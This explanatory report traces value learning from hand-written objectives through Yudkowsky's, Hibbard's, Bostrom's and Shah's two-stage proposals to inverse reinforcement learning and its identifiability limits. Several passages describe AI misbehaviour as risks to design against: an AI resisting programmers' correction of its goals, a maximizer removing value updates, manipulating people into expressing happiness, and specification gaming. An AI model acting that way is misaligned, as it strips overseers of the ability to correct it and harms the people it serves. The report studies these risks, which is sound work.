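# Learn First, Then Maximize: The Two-Stage Picture of Value Learning and How Training with Human Feedback Departed from It

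## Hand-written objectives and the plan to learn them instead

Value learning is AI safety research that aims to get an AI system's objective from evidence about what people want, such as their choices, instructions or answers to questions, so that nobody has to write the objective down. In many proposals of the 2010s, a learning procedure would infer what humans value, and a powerful optimizer would then maximize the finished result. This report calls that the learn-then-maximize picture. Today's language models are trained more loosely. Developers collect human judgments, train the model against them and may then collect more. The two-stage picture borrowed much from an older plan, in which programmers would write the objective by hand.

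### Utilities, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome, or every possible history of the world, a number, with higher meaning better. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here o runs over the outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. Expected-utility maximization means choosing the act with the largest sum.

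A machine that maximizes expected utility needs the right distances between outcomes as well as the right ranking, whether the numbers come from a programmer or a learning algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

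Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, usually uses a reward function, a rule that scores the system's steps or outputs. Training pushes the system toward behaviour with a large total score. Stuart Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, uses backgammon to show how reward differs from utility. The reward can be written in one line, since it is zero for every move until the game ends and then a number between –192 and +192. The utility of a position in the middle of the game is far more complicated, because it averages over all the dice rolls still to come. A short scoring rule can therefore define a task even when nobody could list its good and bad positions.

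A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, defines a policy in its textbook as a function from states to actions; today it is usually a neural network. An optimizer is a process that searches for the actions, or the policy, that score highest on a given objective. In the umbrella example, the three numbers are the objective, and comparing the two sums is the optimizer. With the original numbers, the resulting policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%.

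### The standard model

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the older design the standard model of AI, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." He traces it to a long tradition about rational action. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, and in the eighteenth Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility as the quantity to average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory axioms in 1944. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

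AI researchers of the 1940s and 1950s settled on a notion of intelligence in which a machine was intelligent to the extent that its actions were likely to achieve its objectives. A route planner, for example, receives a cost function and a destination and finds the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and learns the policy with the largest expected total. Control theorists, statisticians and economists also use methods that start from a given objective, and, as Russell complains, they have little to offer on how to find out what people really want.

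In chess or Go, the rules supply the objective. Outside games there are no such rules, which is why researchers gave up on writing the objective by hand. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people have very little chance of specifying what they want completely and correctly, and that errors grow more dangerous as machines grow more capable, because a capable machine will gather resources and resist interference in order to reach the objective as stated. His practical example is the recommendation algorithm that maximizes clicks and ends up making users more predictable clickers, though he supports it with a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is better read as an illustration than as a finding. Stronger support came from experience with specification gaming, in which a system scores well by the letter of its objective while doing something its designers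 never intended. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah cites that experience, along with conceptual arguments, for the view that hard thinking alone is unlikely to produce a good specification, since even small errors can lead to bad results. For some tasks it is hard to see what one would write in the first place. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish, where people can say which is better but have no formula for deciding.

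### From writing the objective to learning it

Value learning relies on people's ability to judge what they cannot define. Russell compares this ability to hearing the difference between "cat" and "cut", which any English speaker can do, though almost none could write down the acoustic rule. If people know their values in this sense, their behaviour carries information that a programmer could not type in. Shah points out that machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis in a vast space, so perhaps it could find the right utility function. He uses the term "ambitious value learning" for trying to learn, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function good enough that a machine maximizing it would serve humans better than they could serve themselves.

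A commenter under Shah's post doubted that learning an objective avoids the difficulty of writing one, because an instruction to learn from human data is itself a specification. Somebody has to decide what counts as the human, what to do when people contradict themselves, and which of the many goals consistent with a piece of behaviour is the real one. Each of these choices can go wrong in the same way as a hand-written objective. Shah largely agreed, and had already planned to make most of the same points in the next posts in his series. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Learning replaces a description of everything people value with a description of how to infer their values from evidence, and whether the second description is easier to get right is a substantive question about human behaviour.

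Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described the approach in three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and try to make the world better according to them. He liked that work could start at once. Researchers could build systems that guess what a user wants in a narrow domain, see where they fail, and learn early whether control of AI was falling behind its capabilities.

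In the mid-2010s, the crudest version of the plan was to apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, to a large record of human behaviour such as the internet. This would produce a reward function representing human values, and ordinary reinforcement learning would then train an AI to maximize it. The plan suited the technology of the day, when the most impressive systems were game players such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They could maximize a score extremely well but could not predict what people would prefer. OpenAI did not announce GPT-2, an early language model, until February 2019. It was natural to think that engineers were already solving maximization and that the objective was what was missing.

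The people who discussed this sketch said at the time that it was naive. Russell presented a version in which a robot observes human behaviour, learns the human's reward function and behaves according to it, and then he pointed out two flaws. A robot that adopts its owner's reward function may end up wanting coffee for itself. It also learns less by watching a person make coffee efficiently than it would from a person who stops to teach it. Christiano doubted the inference itself, because to outperform people, a system has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. People worried less about the maximizing step. Some academics, mostly older ones, assumed that one could feed the learned reward to any AI able to maximize an arbitrary reward function, perhaps even one built with the symbolic methods that came before modern machine learning. With hindsight, the sketch was a reasonable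 guess for its time, and some of the problems people found in it later appeared in language models.

### Four assumptions

The learn-then-maximize picture rests on four assumptions. All four appear in Shah's post, which is unusually explicit about its premises.

1. There is an explicit place for an objective. In Shah's model the utility function may come from data or from a designer, but either way it "must be an explicit part of the AI that is then maximized."
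2. Inference comes before action. Shah lists the use of a utility function "before it has converged" among the practical problems that he leaves out.
3. At some point the objective is finished. The handover is the moment when the designers stop treating the learned function as an estimate and give it to the optimizer as the thing to maximize.
4. A separate optimizer accepts whatever objective it receives. Shah assumes that the system can maximize the learned function perfectly, which he equates with infinite computing power and a perfect model of the environment.

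Shah was asking whether one could define the behaviour people would want from an AI, leaving aside how to compute it, so this should not be read as an engineering proposal. He allowed himself impractical resources, such as data on how a person would react in an arbitrarily complicated simulation with false memories of their life so far. He adopted the model "by fiat", and told readers he thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

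Christiano's version separated the two stages less strictly from the start. His system might work alongside the user and ask clarifying questions, so some of the learning would happen while it acted. Shah, introducing Christiano's essay in his own series, told readers they could just as well picture a system that learns a utility function from data and then maximizes it. Researchers used the two-stage picture partly as a simplification, to isolate one hard problem at a time, and not everyone who used it meant to build such a system.

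### Three separate questions

It is easy to confuse whether the objective in such a design is a separate component, whether the system learns it before acting, and whether anyone ever treats it as finished. A system that learns its objective before acting can keep learning it afterward, though the phrase "learn first, then act" suggests otherwise. Four robots that decide each morning whether to hand the walker an umbrella can illustrate these distinctions.

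| Robot | Separate objective? | Learning before action? | Objective ever final? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records the walker's choices for a year, fixes the three utilities, then calculates every morning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same, but revises the utilities whenever the walker complains | Yes | Yes, with more later | No |
| Starts on the first day from a rough guess, revises it for a month, then fixes it | Yes | No | Yes |
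| Records the walker's choices for a year, then copies the habit without any utilities | No | Yes, but it learns a habit and not a score | No objective to finish |

Only the robot in the top row fits the learn-then-maximize picture.

Treating estimated utilities as final does no harm when the robot can never learn more about them. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the walker's utilities are 5, 0 and 10 or 4, 2 and 8, and gives each set a probability of one half. (Suppose also that both sets are on the same scale, which isn't guaranteed, since stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change which action maximizes its expected value.) The averages are 4.5, 1 and 9. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4.5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, so the robot hands over the umbrella. A robot certain of the averages would do the same, so if this one can never find out more,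 its designers may as well treat the averages as final.

If the robot can ask first, half the time it will learn that the original numbers are correct and hand over the umbrella, scoring 5. The other half it will learn that the alternative numbers are correct and leave the umbrella at home, scoring 4.4. The average is 4.7, which is 0.2 more than it can expect without asking, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than that. More generally, Russell argues that averaging over possible objectives is legitimate when the uncertainty can never shrink, but invalid when further evidence may arrive. He sees the main difference between the standard model and his own proposal as the flow of preference information from people to machines at "run-time", while the system is already in use.

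Later designs differed on these points. Assistance games keep a reward function, shared by a human and a machine, but only the human knows it at the start, and the machine learns about it while acting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually keeps a separate reward model, trained on human judgments to predict how good a behaviour is. Whether that model is ever final depends on how the developers run the training. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still groups it with inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, because all three assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

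## What the early proposals kept from the hand-written design

An AI design can take its values from data and otherwise keep the structure of the hand-written design, in which one optimizer maximizes a separate objective. Between 2001 and 2018, a small group of writers, several of whom knew and cited one another, described how a powerful AI might learn human values. Six of their texts are a fair test of how much of the older structure these proposals kept. All six have a separate objective, but only Shah's, which he offered as a simplifying model, makes all four assumptions of the learn-then-maximize picture.

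### Goals as guesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about values, and asked how an AI could recover from them. He divided the task into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought structure was the part that nobody would solve in the ordinary course of AI research.

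Yudkowsky argued that an AI certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction, even without malice or an instinct for survival. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers try to delete one. If the AI stops them, its future self will pursue all three goals. If it lets them go ahead, its future self will pursue only two. By its current goals, stopping them is better. Lesser goals don't cause this problem. A robot that fetches an umbrella because rain is likely loses nothing by dropping the errand when the forecast changes. Yudkowsky wanted the highest goals to work the same way. They would be "hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of Friendliness", and what the programmers typed would be evidence about them.

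He illustrated this with 100,000 possible worlds. An action is friendly in 90,000 of them, and the programmer wrongly calls it unfriendly in only 9 of those. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer also objects in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where the action is unfriendly. If the programmer objects, the AI must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and the action is friendly in only 9 of them, so the probability that it is friendly drops from 90% to about 0.1%. The AI gains nothing by keeping the programmer quiet, because that would not make the action friendlier.

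Yudkowsky warned that attaching numbers to goals does not achieve this by itself. If a goal's "probability" rises whenever someone presses a key, the number is actually a weight, and the system will end up trying to get the key pressed.

This design loosely keeps one of the four assumptions, the separate objective. The AI compares a picture of the world it wants with predictions of what its actions will do, but Yudkowsky cautioned that a goal drawn as one box in his diagrams might be a tangle of memories inside the machine. He dropped the handover and the rule that learning comes before action. In one of his comic dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The improved version stops to ask whether that is what the programmer meant.

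### Fixing the procedure instead of the values

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should aim to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would make much longer extrapolations of this kind for everyone alive, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results were too scattered or contradictory, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

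Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to write an AI's values by hand. He pictured human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components, U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on. Ten commandments could at best copy the first ten components, and would do it badly. An AI that followed them would override everything left out. For example, it might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty.

Some of this resembles the learn-then-maximize picture. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, described how the proposal might work. An early AI would learn human values, extrapolate them and build a utility function from the result. Yudkowsky considered something close to a handover, in which a person he called the "Last Judge" would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the programmers set the process irrevocably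 in motion.

The programmers, however, would launch a procedure for finding out what people want that could rewrite or abolish itself if people's extrapolated wishes called for it. Yudkowsky therefore named it an "initial dynamic". He rejected the more obvious plan of granting each person's own extrapolated wishes because the programmers would then have to permanently decide, on the first try, how one person's wishes affect another's.

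Yudkowsky still wanted part of the AI's goal system to be permanent. His list of technical requirements began with an "abstract invariant" that would survive while the AI rewrote its own code. His 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* also requires the AI's values to come through a billion self-modifications unchanged, although they should not be a collection of things the programmers happened to like. He had made the method for finding the values permanent, instead of the values. He explained this change in the language of the older plan. Once he had admitted that the programmers might be wrong, he next thought that a maximizer with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with it, so he needed a utility function that people could correct.

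### Hibbard's two agents

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed the most literal two-stage design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Translation programs that learned from large samples of real language had done better than programs built on linguists' rules, and Hibbard reasoned that values might also be better learned than written by hand. But learning values accurately would take a powerful AI, which would be safe only if it had already learned them.

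His way out was to let one agent learn and a different agent act. The learning agent watches people for a period that its designers choose and then reports a model of the world, including the people in it. It picks the program that best explains its record of observations:

λ(h) = the q that maximizes P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|)

Here h is the record, q is a candidate program, P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the record, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit divides the weight by four, so a longer program gets more weight than a shorter one only if it makes the record much more probable.

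Hibbard proved that this agent reports its model honestly and does nothing else. Its score depends only on the program and on a record that is already complete, so the agent cannot raise it by changing how it reports. It also makes no predictions, so it cannot foresee what people will do with the report. The proof is sound, but it leaves out much of the design. To learn how people respond to actions, the agent needs someone to act, and Hibbard gave that job to many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents". These surrogates have to be safe before anyone has learned human values. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explained that each surrogate would talk to only one person and never to other surrogates, so that none could build a model of society. That limits what they can do, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the proof.

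The second agent uses the finished model to choose actions. It shows a possible future to a simulated version of each living person and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then combines the ratings:

u = (1/N) · Σ f(u_d)

N is the number of people, u_d is the rating from person d, and f is a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. The agent maximizes the expected total of this utility over time, with a small discount for later years. Hibbard used simulations of people as they are when the agent starts work, because an agent that asked their future selves could score well by making them easier to please. He also fixed the list of people, because the agent might otherwise create new ones who rate everything highly.

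Hibbard's design matches the learn-then-maximize picture, except that he never made the handover final. In 2012 he thought the second agent should relearn people's values from time to time, though he worried about the risks. By 2014 he had decided that it must, because an AI serving outdated values would be like a modern society run on the prejudices of past centuries. He knew that a maximizer would have reason to remove such updates, because they lower its score by its present utility function. He therefore made them part of the agent's definition, so that the agent does not weigh them up like other actions. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, a later comparison with Russell's book, Hibbard (2019) stressed that the modelled values are "not static" and that the agent might relearn them at every time step.

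### A fixed goal with unknown contents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom started from the older plan. He imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote a human value, such as happiness, and so looks for a utility function that captures it. He listed writing the function by hand as one option. The others included artificial evolution and reinforcement learning, according to *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading guide to the book.

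To explain value learning, Bostrom supposed that someone has written down a set of values and sealed them in an envelope. In *Superintelligence* the AI's final goal is "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The AI cannot read the contents at first, but it can assign probabilities to hypotheses about them and revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. Its goal stays the same while its estimate of what the goal requires improves. It also acts from the start. The follow-up guide, *Superintelligence 21*, compares it to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs, and who follows a best guess while finding out more. Daniel Dewey had already expressed the same idea mathematically in his 2011 value learner.

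Bostrom's agent therefore has a fixed final goal but never a finished objective in the learn-then-maximize sense. Yudkowsky said in 2001 that goals should be open to correction, whereas Bostrom kept the goal fixed and let the agent's estimate of what it requires change. The two designs would behave alike in many situations, but Bostrom's makes it clearer that someone has to choose the envelope. The same guide lists three candidates from the book: whatever people refer to when they talk about the good, whatever AIs elsewhere in the universe value, and what a simulated person would report after an enormous amount of thought.

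Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) credits the phrase "value learning problem" to Dewey and to Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. It defines the problem as building systems that first learn human values and then act on them, which is the two-stage order. Soares, however, was mostly worried about what the training data would leave out. He considered an AI that learns from examples to value happy people and then looks for the highest-scoring world. Nearly all of its examples show people of ordinary size who matter morally. But the world with the most happy-looking figures would be filled with very small ones, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little moral worth. Soares wanted the system to notice that the examples had not settled whether such figures count, and to ask its operators. Some learning would then continue after the main training,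 and he did not say when it should end.

| Text | Separate objective? | Learning before action? | Objective ever final? | Optimizer accepts any objective? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes, as uncertain goals | No | No | Mostly, but the AI must also seek correction |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Yes | Largely | No, though the programmers launch the procedure only once | Mostly, but the goal system must stay stable as the AI rewrites itself |
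| Hibbard, 2012 and 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes | No | The goal is fixed, the estimate of it never is | Yes |
| Soares | Yes | Mostly, with later questions | Left open | Yes |
| *What is ambitious value learning?*, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and perfectly |

### Why the separate objective survived

Hibbard's equations are the best evidence that these writers kept part of the hand-written design. He took a framework in which an agent maximizes a given utility function, left the rule for choosing actions unchanged, and used learning only to fill in the function. He also argued from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that any other framework would serve preferences that obey the theorem's axioms less well. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) likewise assumed "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility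 function", citing Dewey and Hibbard. Shah's definition makes the continuity almost explicit, since nothing else in the model depends on whether the function was learned or written by hand.

The influence of the hand-written design explains the timing of learning less well. A programmer has to finish writing a utility function before the machine runs, so one would expect proposals based on that design to have the machine learn everything first and then lock the result. Hibbard did put learning first, but for a separate safety reason, and he chose not to lock the result. Yudkowsky gave up final goals because he understood how a hand-written maximizer would resist changes to them, so the older design influenced him partly as an example of what to avoid.

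The simplest explanation for Shah's model is that he was idealizing deliberately, since he stipulated it without arguing for it. He noted that others justify the model by appealing to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or to AIXI, or by treating it as the natural idealization of reinforcement learning. AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that weighs every computable model of its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, which no computer could do. Hibbard was also idealizing, and admitted in 2014 that this universe lacks the resources to compute his equations exactly.

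Other researchers meant the model as a forecast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced AI to obey expected utility theory, even while accepting that people often do not. But the theorem only lets an observer describe a consistent agent in terms of a utility function. The function need not be anywhere inside the agent, so the theorem gives no reason to build a separate part that holds it. A robot that copies the walker's umbrella habit might choose consistently enough for an observer to work out its utilities, yet have no component storing them that an engineer could read or replace.

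A third possibility is that the picture came from engineering, independently of the debate about superintelligence. Inverse reinforcement learning dates from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell, and *Superintelligence 21* mentions a quadcopter that used it to infer what its teacher wanted. Someone who worked on such machines could easily arrive at "infer the reward, then optimize it". But the two lines of work met late. In 2019 Hibbard said that a weakness of his 2012 paper was that it cited no research on inverse reinforcement learning. By 2016 Sotala could list the method as a standard suggestion. The engineers also often had more modest aims. Shah points out that much of this work tries to imitate a human demonstrator, which at best matches human performance.

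The engineering line was also less separate from the superintelligence writing than it looks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces the use of reward and utility in machine learning back to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, which is where the superintelligence writers got theirs. The best reading of the texts is that everyone took the separate objective from decision theory, Shah made it final to simplify, and robotics later supplied a practical method of inference. This reading rests on a handful of documents, and a shared formula is weak evidence of who influenced whom, because writers who wanted to be precise about goals had little other mathematics to use.

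### The learning rule is also hand-written

The commenter who told Shah that an instruction to learn from data is itself a specification also argued that such an instruction only looks short. Human values are too complicated to write down, and a pointer to everything people have ever done might seem to avoid that problem. But the commenter said that somebody would still have to decide how to interpret the data, and that the facts would not settle that decision, even with access to people's brains.

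Shah, who largely agreed, applied the same point to another commenter's two-step proposal for learning values. The AI would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, for instance in safety and free from manipulation. It would then derive the full utility function from the lives they would lead under those conditions. Shah replied that this was still ambitious value learning, "with a hardcoded structure" for inferring the utility function. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go within a search procedure its programmers had written. The proposal assumes that people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this assumption was better than most of its kind, and possibly good enough, but that it could still be false. People might say they want no manipulation when they would have been better off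 letting the AI argue with them about their values. The other commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, and said he asked for protection only because he did not know how to be persuaded safely.

Hibbard's design contains several hand-written value judgments of this kind. Everyone's ratings run from 0 to 1, which gives a mildly annoyed person as much say as a desperate one. The curve f, which Hibbard later called a hack, favours the worst-off. Parents or guardians answer for small children. Each choice is defensible, but none was learned from data. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar choice in his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

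In 2001 Hibbard suggested that an AI learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce its own behaviour. By 2014 he conceded that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. Readers disputed in the comments under *Superintelligence 21* whether value learners avoid this problem. The guide argued that an AI which treats the word "friendly" as a clue to something hidden has no reason to trick people into saying it, because that would make the clue unreliable. One reader replied that the word also labels the training examples, so a machine could just as well learn to force people to say it. Another answered that this would not happen if the machine's model separated the label from the thing it labels. Both were right about the machine they had in mind, and which one gets built depends on how the designers relate the label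 to what it labels.

Learning can still help despite this objection, because a rule that keeps accepting evidence can repair some of its own mistakes. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that errors in content become small risks once an AI can learn better content. But nothing else in the system will catch errors in the part that decides what counts as a correction. The objection is therefore most serious for a design that stops learning before it starts maximizing, because a flaw in the learning rule then becomes a permanent flaw in the objective.

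### The case for a separate objective

If hand-written assumptions are unavoidable, a good argument for keeping the objective separate is that people can then inspect them. Taylor et al. (2016) consider an AI that should find a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. They report that naive attempts to write such an objective usually produce functions that reward unintended behaviour, and that researchers discover this by inspecting the functions. Researchers can do this before building anything. A system that has only learned habits has no formula to inspect, so its designers may not discover a problem until the system misbehaves.

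Learning takes away some of this advantage, because a person can read a hand-written function line by line, but a learned one may be an enormous program or network. Hibbard conceded that people would not know how to understand human behaviour by examining his learned model, and designed his second agent to question the simulated people in ordinary language instead. People can still test a separate objective by giving it a thousand invented situations, including dangerous ones, and seeing which it scores highest, without letting any machine act on the scores. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would have been a check of this kind on a single, very large case.

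A separate objective can also be reused in new circumstances. Suppose a shop starts selling a hooded coat that keeps the walker dry and leaves their hands nearly free. The walker would value this at 8 on the earlier scale, where staying dry under an umbrella is worth 5. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving everything at home is worth only 4, so a robot that knows the scale can recommend the coat at once. A robot that has copied a year of umbrella habits has no basis for recommending the coat, because no coat appears in its records. Engineers could also use the same scale with a better planner without collecting the data again.

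Sotala gives a reason to be careful with this kind of reuse. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above the land without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, a decision the Supreme Court upheld in 1946. The change was easy to accept because the old rule had never been about keeping aircraft away, and landowners lost little. A utility function fitted to people's earlier preferences would have included their wish for ownership to extend upward forever, but not their reasons for it. Without those reasons, a machine could not have determined that the preference should give way.

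## The first stage: inferring an objective from behaviour

The inference stage takes a record of what people did and produces a reward or utility function. The algorithm also needs a model of what each action tends to lead to, a discount factor, and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's goals produce their actions. Some engineers only want a machine to copy a skill, and they can accept a wrong reward function if the copy works. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is mainly about a more demanding use, in which the function should capture what the person really wants. The learn-then-maximize picture requires even more. Nobody corrects the function once the optimizer has it, and the optimizer will compare outcomes that nobody in the record faced, so the function must rank those correctly too.

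### Learning to drive from a driver

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted a model of how people and animals learn, and a way to give artificial agents a reward function that nobody had to write. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero for every outcome, which makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose to prefer reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

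Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for learning from an expert. Their example was highway driving. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, staying in the middle lane and much else, and although both of them could drive, they did not trust themselves to put a number on each consideration. They assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of features that the programmer can list:

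R(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + w₂·φ₂(s) + …

Here, s is the current situation, φ₁ might be 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are unknown. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats two steps. It looks for the weights that give the expert the largest lead over every policy found so far, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead.

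At that point the algorithm can mix its policies into one that accumulates almost the same features as the expert. If the expert and the copy both spend 40 minutes of every hour in the middle lane and change lanes six times, they score the same on those two features whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that the copy performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard. They also pointed out that the algorithm may never find the expert's real weights. The method therefore already has an optimizer inside its inference stage, and it guarantees a good policy rather than the correct weights. A designer who gave the last set of weights to a stronger optimizer on different roads would have no such guarantee.

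### The noisy-choice model

Real drivers miss turnings, so later researchers dropped the idea that a demonstration must beat every alternative. Most of them assume instead that people usually choose what is better for them, and that big mistakes are rarer than small ones:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, Q(a) is the option's value including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the options. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

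Economists used the formula before IRL researchers did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. Economists usually suppose that people choose perfectly but act on passing wants that an observer can't see. The first researchers to use the formula in IRL, in 2007, treated the randomness in people's choices as error. Both interpretations fit the same data, but they have different implications for how a machine should help. If someone sometimes picks salad because of a real craving, a helpful machine should sometimes serve it, but if those choices are mistakes, the machine should never serve it.

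The model has done well in practice. One early system correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test set of taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. Google Maps later fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

Now suppose a person picks cake over salad 73% of the time. With only two options, the formula reduces to:

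β × (value of cake − value of salad) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

Any β other than zero fits, as long as the difference in value changes to match.

| β | The person | Value of cake minus value of salad | A maximizer serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Chooses fairly reliably | 0.5 | Cake |
| 1 | Chooses less reliably | 1 | Cake |
| −1 | Tends to choose against their own interest | −1 | Salad |

Watching another thousand meals would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but would not rule out any of the rows. Confusing the top two rows does little harm. Skalse and Abate prove that using the wrong positive β only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This assumes one β for everything. If someone is careful with money but careless about dessert, a machine that uses a single β will misjudge how much they value one relative to the other. A negative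 β reverses the ranking, and it roughly describes a dieter who regrets most of those cakes.

Assigning probabilities to different values of β doesn't solve the problem. If the machine gives β = 1 a probability of 80% and β = −1 a probability of 20%, the expected advantage of cake is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so it serves cake. Both hypotheses predict the same meals, so the probabilities never change, and what the machine serves depends on the ones it started with. As Shah notes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an AI with nothing left to learn ends up maximizing a single function anyway. The robot in the umbrella example could avoid this by asking, but an answer is also behaviour, so the machine still needs an assumption about how honest and well informed people's answers are.

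### When the behavioural model is right

Even an observer who knows β learns only the differences between options in the same situation. Cake at 1 and salad at 0 predict the same choices as cake at 5 and salad at 4. For a single meal this is harmless. When choices follow one another, the ambiguity takes a more troublesome form, because an algorithm can change the reward for each action like this without changing behaviour:

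r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(next situation)] − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, E is the average over what may happen next, and h is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The change adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. Over a whole sequence the bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the person started, so the ranking of choices stays the same.

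*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) both conclude that, if people follow the noisy-choice model, expert behaviour determines the reward up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general situations and actions, and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the expert never goes. This is a serious problem for a learn-then-maximize design, because a powerful optimizer may well go there.

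Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability, −0.31 for cake and −1.31 for salad. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, whatever the reasons for it, because it includes everything that usually follows from an action in the reward for the action itself. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives an example of the same confusion. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu, but an IRL system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. The mistake makes no difference while the vaccine works. If the vaccine stopped working, Miriam would stop going, but a machine with the wrong reward would keep booking her appointments.

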